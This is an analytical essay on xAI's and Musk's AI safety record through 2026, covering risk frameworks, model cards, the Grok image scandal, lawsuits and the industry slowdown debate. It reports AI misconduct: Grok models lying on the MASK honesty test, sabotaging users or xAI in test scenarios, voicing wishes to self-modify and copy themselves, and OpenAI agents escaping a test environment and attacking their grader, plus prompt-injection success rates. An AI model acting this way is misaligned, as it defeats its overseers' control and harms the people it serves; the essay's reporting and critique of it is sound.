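Most of the draft plan's limits, the test results that would stop a release, were placeholders, with "X%" where the number should be and a suggestion beside it. For loss of control, xAI suggested that Grok should lie less than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers. It also suggested limits based on *Utility Engineering*, a study that inferred models' values from forced choices. To pass, a model would have to favour outcomes that gave it less coercive power and show some willingness to let people change its values. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, co-authored both studies.

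xAI promised an update within three months. It missed that deadline, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported, and published the final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on 20 August. Two more versions followed.

| Version | Limit for loss of control | Limit for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Suggested: under 50% lying on MASK, plus limits on preferring power and resisting correction | Suggested scores on six tests of biology and hacking |
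| August 2025 | Under 1 in 2 on MASK | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry |
| December 2025 | Same | Same |
| June 2026 | No number | No number |

In August, xAI dropped the limits on power and correction, which were the ones closest to what Musk had been warning about since 2014. It also called it "speculation" in the August text that a superintelligent system might escape its developers and harm the public, although Musk was still warning of annihilation that year. xAI weakened its emergency promises from the draft, where it would "immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat and shut down a system that made a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely, to a final version in which it "may" do these things.

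The part on biological and chemical weapons was much better. xAI worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to identify five steps at which an attacker would need help, from planning to laboratory methods. Separate AI filters scan conversations for these narrow subjects and block the reply. The filters are meant to prevent mass deaths, and they give xAI no reason to interfere with anyone's politics. For cyberattacks, the company relied on Grok's ordinary refusals because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

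The limit of 1 in 20 could still let a persistent user get restricted answers. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions would pass. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96^20). However, a weapon requires many correct answers, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying.

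The limit on lying drew more criticism. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is mostly right. A model that lies on a typical MASK question is following instructions that reward a false statement, so a high rate of lying may show that the model is too obedient, whereas Musk fears one that disobeys. But people who supervise an AI rely partly on what it tells them, so its honesty is still worth measuring.

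Setting the limit at half is harder to defend. A model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and pass. In the original study, the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have passed and Grok 2 would have failed. If Musk is right that training an AI to lie is deadly, his company should have set a much lower limit than one its competitors had already met.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both numbers. xAI wrote it to comply with SB 53, the California law on which it had taken no public position, and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

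xAI removed the numerical risk thresholds from its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June. The new version adds harmful manipulation as a separate risk and promises a full assessment at least once a year. It also acknowledges that the most advanced models can already give attackers meaningful help with hacking. xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it no longer states what result would make them unacceptable, so outsiders cannot check the promise. Fixed thresholds can become obsolete, which is a reason to replace bad ones, but xAI has not published better ones.

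### Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 while the framework was still a draft. It published no model card, the usual report on a model's safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, set this beside Musk's old remark that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Researchers at competitors objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Both worked for rivals, but neither had much to gain by inventing a missing document.

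Other AI companies also had imperfect records on safety reporting. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not among the most advanced models. xAI could not use that excuse for Grok 4, which it advertised as the most intelligent model in the world. Hendrycks said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results.

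xAI published the results six weeks after the release, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The delay mattered because the version for developers, with its safeguards removed, scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts average 22.1%. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38.4%. xAI called biology Grok's area of highest concern, though being able to answer such questions is not the same as being able to make a weapon.

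With safeguards on, Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request. That result depended heavily on its system prompt, which included xAI's refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, or tricks for getting around safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes in an update that xAI apparently added these instructions in late August. If so, the scores apply to Grok as it was when xAI published the model card, and the public had been using a less protected version since July.

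### What the model cards report

Six days after setting its limit on lying, xAI reported that one of its models had exceeded it. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, built for programming, lied in 71.9% of MASK examples. xAI attributed this to safety training that taught the model to answer anything that did not show clear criminal intent. It expected few people to use the model as a general assistant, and so concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

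The framework made no exception for programming models. A model that works on a company's software can do harm by lying, for instance by claiming to have fixed a fault it has not fixed. xAI later built a test for this behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that 84% of Grok 4.5's claims about its own work were fully true, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. xAI designed and ran the test itself, but the test addresses a more practical danger than most MASK questions do.

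After August 2025, xAI routinely published model cards, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September. The three cards in the table are based on largely the same tests.

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful tasks accepted when working as an agent | 14% | 17% | 30% |
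| Successful attacks using planted instructions | 2% | 26.9% | 33% |
| Lying on MASK | 43% | 71.9% | 27% |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. By these tests, Grok became more honest but easier to misuse as an agent. Its resistance to attacks declined after November 2025, when xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* reported that no more than 5% succeeded. This decline matters more for catastrophic risk than anything Grok says in a chat, because an agent can take actions.

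xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the company's most serious published work on loss of control. xAI used an automated tool to put Grok in detailed invented situations, some of them designed to tempt it into sabotage. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. It did so mostly when it had extensive powers and saw evidence of terrible harm, such as an operator deliberately flooding a village. Most people would want a human employee to intervene in that case, but an AI that overrides its operator whenever it judges this right is also what people who worry about control are afraid of.

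xAI also asked Grok what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. Grok expressed a wish to modify itself, become more intelligent, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. This may be no more than an imitation of science fiction. But Musk has argued that an AI curious about the universe would be safe, and gaining intelligence and copying itself are the kinds of behaviour that Bostrom expected from almost any ambitious machine. xAI deserves credit for publishing the answer.

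xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers a stronger model but has less on loss of control. It describes Grok 4.6 as more autonomous than any earlier model and measures how well it can help with AI research, but it gives no results for sabotage. Its section on behaviour contains only a test of flattery and a new version of MASK, on which Grok lied 1.9% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the earlier 27%, because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but xAI gives no score under the old rules to show how much of the improvement is real.

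Grok 4.6's results on misuse are stronger. It refused every dangerous request in xAI's tests on biological and chemical weapons. On the company's hacking test, it complied with 6.9% of requests it should have refused, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so the comparison probably favors Grok. Still, the results suggest that a company can be hostile to "woke" safeguards and careful about weapons and hacking. According to the same card, Grok scored below the "safety thresholds" in xAI's framework, although the framework's June version contains no such numbers.

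xAI has also become quicker to publish its cards. Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5, which Musk called "maximally truth-seeking", on 8 July 2026, and its card is dated 14 July. Six days is much better than six weeks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information no later than a new model's release, however, so the gap could be a legal problem unless xAI had put out an earlier version.

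### Which requests xAI refuses

The list of prohibited requests in the Grok Code Fast 1 card shows where xAI separates safety from censorship. It has 12 entries, including child sexual abuse, terrorism, weapons, ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure. None covers hateful, offensive or false speech. Most conservatives who complain about AI censorship would probably support every entry, except perhaps the one on illegal drugs.

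In the Grok 4 card, however, xAI listed political bias alongside deception and manipulation, under tendencies that can make a model harder to control. To measure it, xAI asked Grok pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and vice versa. Another model scored the difference in tone between the two answers from 0 (none) to 1 (significant). Grok averaged 0.36, which could mean that about a third of the pairs differed significantly or that nearly three-quarters differed somewhat.

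This is a good test of fairness, but a warmer tone towards one party is weak evidence of whether people can still switch the model off. xAI filed political slant under loss of control, treating the two subjects as one project, as Musk does when he says woke AI could kill people. The company did not keep this up. It omitted the test for its programming model and from the Grok 4.20 card, included a test of "epistemic bias" for Grok 4.5, and reported none for Grok 4.6.

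### How outsiders grade xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. The only other companies to fail were DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, which came last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers.

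Musk can't easily dismiss the institute as a censor or a competitor's ally, since he has funded it and signed its pause letter. But its reviewers consider current harms as well as catastrophes, so the overall grade combines the two meanings of safety. It doesn't show how much of xAI's fall came from poor planning for disasters and how much from the scandal over Grok's images. The changes to xAI's framework and model cards would alone have justified a lower mark for planning.

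### The rules it accepted and fought

In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they follow the EU's AI Act. The code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

| Rule | Subject | What xAI did | Ground it gave | Position |
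|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Catastrophic and other large-scale risks | Signed | It supports AI safety | xAI's 2026 framework uses the chapter's terms |
| EU code, other chapters | Transparency and copyright | Did not sign | Harm to innovation, and "over-reach" on copyright | xAI must show by other means that it obeys the Act |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | Published a framework to comply | None | In force since January 2026 |
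| AB 2013 (California) | Summaries of training data | Sued in December 2025 | Trade secrets, forced speech and vagueness | A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 |
| SB 24-205 (Colorado) | Discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Sued in April 2026 | Mainly free speech | The state replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one due in 2027 |

In the California case, xAI argued that its choice of training data was a trade secret and that forcing it to publish a description would take its property without compensation. It also made a free speech claim, but its complaint was mainly commercial. Judge Jesus Bernal was not persuaded that the law was probably unconstitutional, so it stayed in force while the case continued.

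xAI had already complied. Its December 2025 framework ends with a disclosure "issued pursuant to" the law it had just challenged in court. It revealed very little, stating that Grok had learned from "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and that xAI had the necessary rights to its data. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* later gave somewhat more, including that the model had learned from over a billion images, some of them from X. A company can evidently describe its data in general terms without handing competitors a recipe. On a related matter, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found that xAI gave some information about how it trains on people's use of its products but did not directly answer the question asked.

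The Colorado suit was closer to Musk's campaign against woke AI. The law required developers to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate in important decisions, but did not count efforts to increase diversity as discrimination. xAI argued that the law would force Grok to adopt the state's views on fairness and race. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while legislators rewrote it. xAI's objection to the diversity exception was serious, because the state was choosing which unequal treatment to allow. Its claim that the law would dictate Grok's opinions was weaker, because the law mainly covered decisions about jobs, loans and housing, not conversation.

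xAI did not sue over any rule about catastrophes. It signed the European chapter on them and wrote a plan for California's law, while it fought rules about data and discrimination. Musk had made much the same distinction in California in 2024. Signing was also cheap, because the safety chapter lets a company write much of its own plan, and the 2026 framework shows how vague such a plan can be.

### The images

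xAI's worst failure involved a content safeguard that had nothing to do with politics. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in sexualised poses or little clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

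Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. British and EU regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. *WIRED* had reported in December that users had got similar pictures of women from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. But neither company had attached its image generator to a social network where anyone could request such a picture in a public reply to the person it showed.

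The Grok 4 model card listed child sexual abuse material among the content xAI's filters blocked, but it reported tests only for written requests, not for image editing. xAI had a rule against this material but failed to apply it to image editing, where people would test the rule most.

Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. When British ministers threatened action against X, he said they wanted any excuse for censorship. Musk himself was conflating a complaint about abuse with the suppression of ideas, since a woman who objects to a fake sexual picture of herself isn't trying to suppress an opinion. His suspicion isn't absurd in general, because some governments do use child protection as an excuse to control speech.

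### "Safety means censorship, in a sense"

CNN reported in January that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal, and that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" Grok. According to *The Washington Post*, the team had two or three people for most of 2025. In February two more of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within two days of each other, bringing the departures to half of the original 12. Neither publicly cited safety concerns as a reason. Igor Babuschkin, who had left in August 2025, said he wanted to support research on AI safety, but he left on friendly terms.

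Former employees then told *The Verge* why some people were unhappy. One said safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Another said Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because, to him, safety "means censorship, in a sense". This is the most direct evidence that Musk himself had stopped separating the two kinds of safety, but the sources were anonymous and were describing what they thought he believed.

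xAI's documents support the former employees only in part. Two months after the article, the company published its audit of Grok 4.20 for sabotage and deception, and it had let outside testers look for scheming, although the card does not give their findings. Somebody at xAI was still working on catastrophic risk. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company also says that it actively hires safety researchers. The former employees' account fits the image scandal much better than it fits the work on weapons, where xAI kept its filters and improved its refusals.

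In 2026 the state of New Mexico and an engineer whom xAI had dismissed also filed lawsuits. Their claims are allegations and give only one side's account.

Musk replied on X to the reports about the safety team. He said that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department with no power would exist only to calm outsiders. He pointed to Tesla and SpaceX, which he said made the safest cars and rockets without one. He is partly right, because a safety team that can't delay a release is of little use, and engineers who think of safety as somebody else's problem build worse products.

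His comparison leaves out the government agencies that check those companies' work. SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket, and NASA had to certify its capsule before astronauts could fly in it. Cars must meet federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall. No agency had to approve Grok before xAI released it. Musk told the governors in 2017 that competition would keep companies from slowing down on their own. Employees whose job is to release the next Grok face the same pressure, and making safety everyone's job does not give any of them the authority to stop a release.

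## 2026: from attacks on Anthropic to "Dario is right"

In February 2026, the month former employees told *The Verge* that safety was dead at xAI, Musk attacked Anthropic, the company people most associate with work on catastrophic risk. In a 12 February post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was biased against whites, Asians and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". He also called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation that month, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

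Musk had some evidence for part of this, since Kim and colleagues had found an older Claude model more willing to let women mock men than to let men mock women. But refusing a joke doesn't amount to hating someone, and an older Claude model had also lied much less than Grok 2 on the MASK honesty test.

The charge was serious by Musk's own argument about woke AI. Anyone who believed the charge should have wanted Anthropic to have as little computing power as possible.

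### The lease

In early May, Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1. The Memphis data centre, which xAI had built for Grok, had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk explained that he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic and that "No one set off my evil detector", NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported. He added that everyone he met "cared a great deal about doing the right thing", according to HotHardware.

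NDTV also reported that SpaceX could take the capacity back if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity", and speculated that Musk might use this against answers he considered woke. The reported wording refers only to harming humanity, but it leaves open who decides what counts as harm. Critics of AI censorship ask the same question about Anthropic's own rules.

The table sets Musk's comments beside the payments that the public knew about at the time.

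| Date in 2026 | Musk on Anthropic | Payments to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Claude is "misanthropic and evil" | None |
| Early May | "No one set off my evil detector" | Price not public |
| 9 July | "I was clearly wrong" | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 |
| 12 September | "Dario is right" | Up to $84.5 billion in total, by a report that month |
| November | Expects Anthropic to keep renting | Up to $120.5 billion in total |

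SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month on 20 May, in its filing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX had taken in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year and lost about $4.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026). Three months' rent at the full rate would be $3.75 billion, or 80% of that revenue. One month's rent was about 33 times what Musk had given OpenAI in its first years.

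The deal then grew. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October for its own share sale. Citing that filing, Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity had been delivered, probably in December. That is about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Anthropic already supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK.

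The $120.5 billion total is the maximum, though, because either company can leave with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If the agreements finished around the end of April and the end of June, Anthropic would pay between $16 billion and $22 billion from December onwards. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel, so SpaceX is the supplier it could drop most easily, which gives Musk a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

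The money is enough to explain why Musk stopped insulting Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that his praise was insincere. He had met the people he was praising, which is a reasonable way to learn about someone's motives. In July he also went further than courtesy to a tenant required. Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, quotes him admitting that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and saying that nobody had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. That ranked his own Grok below a rival, although SpaceX's shareholders benefit when Anthropic, its tenant, does well.

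In these compliments, Musk praised Anthropic's staff and the quality of its models, but he did not take back his February charge about Claude's politics. If he still thought Claude was biased when he rented Anthropic an enormous amount of computing power, he may have decided that decent people would correct its faults before it became dangerous. But in that case, a chatbot's political slant is not deadly in itself, and the danger depends on how careful its makers are. Most likely, he was exaggerating about a competitor in February and never feared Claude as much as his words implied.

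### Losing control and building first

Musk set out his views on AI policy in a July interview with *The Economist*. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026) summarised the recording for Free Republic, a conservative internet forum. By this account, Musk expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all people in about five years and doubted that people would still be in control in ten. He thought nothing could stop AI's momentum, so people should reduce the risk as far as possible and enjoy the abundance AI would bring.

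He also proposed that rival laboratories examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. Competition would give them a reason to be honest about each other's faults, and the government could tell from their objections when it needed to step in. Musk thought AI leaders should also talk regularly about safety, despite his grievances against Sam Altman.

The idea has merits. Engineers at a rival company know better than most officials how a model can fail, and a company that hopes to embarrass a competitor will look hard for faults. But a rival could also exaggerate a fault to delay a better product, or two companies could quietly agree to pass each other's models. Reviewers from a company that was behind, as Musk's was, would also get an early look at the leaders' work. The independent referee he had proposed at Bletchley Park would not have competed with the companies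 it reviewed.

The timing of the reviews is a bigger weakness. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A review shortly before release can't prevent an accident during earlier testing. It also wouldn't necessarily slow anybody down, because a company that finishes a model every month could send each one out for a two-week review and still release one every month.

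In August, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of programming software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant in their industries but that xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) attributes this account to *The Information*, which cited five anonymous insiders.

He also said that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control one day, and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that it makes no difference who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

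But people who lose control of an AI may still influence what it does, just as the way parents raise their children still matters after the children grow up. If an AI keeps the values its makers gave it, whoever builds the first uncontrollable one could have more influence over the future than anyone who comes later. Musk's plan for a curious, truth-seeking AI seems to depend on something like this.

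The defence works only if Musk can instil better values in AI than his competitors can, and if hurrying doesn't spoil the result. He struggled in 2025 just to control Grok's politics. An example with invented numbers shows that the effect of hurrying could matter even more.

Suppose Musk's machine has an 80% chance of treating people well and his rivals' machines have a 70% chance. If he has a 20% chance of finishing first, the overall chance that people are treated well is 72% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7). Now suppose he speeds up and doubles his chance of finishing first to 40%, but his rivals speed up in response, and everyone's machine becomes five percentage points less likely to treat people well. The overall chance falls to 69% (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.65), so Musk would have made the world more dangerous even though his machine was safer than his rivals'.

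His July and August remarks are consistent as predictions, since he expected people to lose control in both, but they are harder to reconcile as policy. Reviewing models requires a company to wait and to trust its rivals with unreleased work, while a company that must build first will see every week of waiting as a loss. Musk could say that he favours reviews for everybody and will race until they exist. That was roughly his position in 2023, and it lets him keep racing as long as nobody sets up the reviews.

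Musk's business decisions don't follow from the August argument either. If human survival depended on his company getting there first, it should not have rented so much hardware to Anthropic, which was ahead. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*, reports that in the same month as the Cursor talk he renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and that he cared more about revenue per chip than about test scores. He may have hoped to use the rent to catch up later, but meanwhile he was helping Anthropic stay ahead.

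### Three words about a slowdown

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

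Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
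3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complied.

He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when Musk signed the letter calling for one, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

About an hour after Amodei posted the essay on X, Musk shared it there and wrote "Dario is right", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. Altman agreed too and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added his support. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The same day,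 *The American Conservative* published a neutral report, Day's (2026) *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

The essay named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks, none of which involves offensive speech. Seven months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic's chatbot evil because of its politics, yet he backed the company's plan to prevent a catastrophe. He had similarly supported SB 1047, a bill by a Democrat whose cultural politics he disliked.

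Musk's interests don't neatly explain his endorsement. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out that Anthropic was a major customer of his, so agreeing with its chief executive was good business. A slowdown might have given Grok time to catch up, but it might also have reduced Anthropic's need for Musk's chips. He had been asking for something like a slowdown for years, so his agreement needs no special explanation. The endorsement also committed him to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he outlined no specific policy, while Altman at least promised to admit evaluators.

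Musk then qualified his statement, adding that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a model that can find flaws in software or help make a weapon would protect people from misuse. But it would not address either of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet a product. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) counted Musk among the leaders who said that AI development needed to slow, which is generous given his qualification.

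### Trump says no

President Trump rejected the idea while he was in Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, describes these events and complains that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position by 17 September.

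The complaint is unfair to Altman. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that when Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", Altman answered indirectly that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Altman had also written on 13 September that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a friend of Musk's, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives.

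Musk seems to have let the matter drop, although he had contradicted Trump in public before, over OpenAI's data centres and a spending bill. Trump's objection was about competition with China, not censorship, so a well-known ally who feared extinction might have had a chance of persuading him, or at least some of his supporters.

### What SpaceXAI did next

Twelve days after the endorsement, Musk said he was cautiously optimistic that SpaceX would match Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 within two to three months. When someone replied that those companies might have better models by then, he said SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could be in "pole position" in about six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). SpaceX released Grok 4.7 that week and was finishing the first stage of training Grok 4.8. Musk thought Grok 5 might be "better than anything".

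The company had fallen short of his June promise to release a completely new model every month for the rest of the year, and he did not present the shortfall as caution. SpaceX reportedly dropped its AI companions in September, and in November it broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. But it also reassigned engineers from another project to improve Grok's core abilities, so the changes look more like an attempt to catch up than a slowdown. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks before the essay appeared.

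On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Still, outsiders could now point to a promise by Musk's company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) says that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

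By then Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

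This is less than Altman promised, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which also welcomes the choice of groups. OpenAI gives the assessors access to some internal resources, depending on what each study needs, whereas an employee could look around and find a problem nobody had thought of. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

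SpaceXAI appears not to have announced a slowdown or any evaluators of this kind. Musk had not promised either, and Hassabis also seems to have supported a slower pace without making a pledge. SpaceXAI had previously let outsiders test Grok for scheming, but that is different from letting them watch how the company trains its models. By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI had both done more by the end of November.

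Musk estimated that his company was third but forecast that it would take the lead within six months. He could reply that limits on the most advanced models should fall first on the companies that make them, but this would be a fair answer about speed only if he expected to remain third. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works before its models become dangerous. In the company's own tests, Grok 4.20 had worked against its user, which is reason enough to let evaluators in early.

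### The midterms and "the Singularity"

Musk spent around $250 million on Republican candidates for Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, according to an NBC News figure that Rediff (2026) cites. That is 25 times what he gave to AI safety research in 2015, but projections after the vote gave Democrats both chambers. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton, one of the candidates Musk backed most heavily, lost a Senate race to James Talarico, who named Musk among the powerful opponents his campaign had taken on.

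The donations show how much Musk was willing to spend on politics, but not that he opposed AI regulation, since people give money to a party for many reasons. He backed the party of a president who had just called the slowdown a conspiracy, and there is no sign that he asked its candidates for anything on catastrophic risk in return.

After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said that her party's first priority should be to pause advanced AI development, regulate the industry and ban artificial superintelligence. Musk replied, "It's a Brave New World". He may have been mocking Ansari by alluding to Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable dictatorship, or he may have meant only that times had changed. Musk had signed a call for a pause in 2023, but he did not say plainly whether he still wanted one.

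He still worried about AI. In October he wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people, possibly including him, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). He didn't explain the term, which comes from video games and means defeating an opponent with a single blow. A machine that can talk almost anyone into anything could threaten human control through speech alone, and neither free expression nor a rule against offensive answers would offer much protection.

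On 20 November a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, with the proof still unverified, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological development. Yann LeCun, a long-standing sceptic, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. He was partly mocking Musk, who has promised self-driving Teslas for years.

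If Musk meant what he wrote, the machine he had feared since 2014 now existed, and a company he had recently called evil had built it with the help of his chips. He welcomed the event in his post and did not call for any action. On the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wrote that superintelligence was arriving, but he warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He urged the industry to leave its "default path", even though Meta was competing just as hard as SpaceX.

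Musk discussed AI's values again in an interview with *Tablet*, a Jewish magazine, around the beginning of December. He predicted that some people would worship superintelligence. Asked whether America would still matter beside machines far smarter than people, he said that he cared about "freedom of action, freedom of thought", the ability to express oneself and a merit-based society. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI with those values, which will make a difference".

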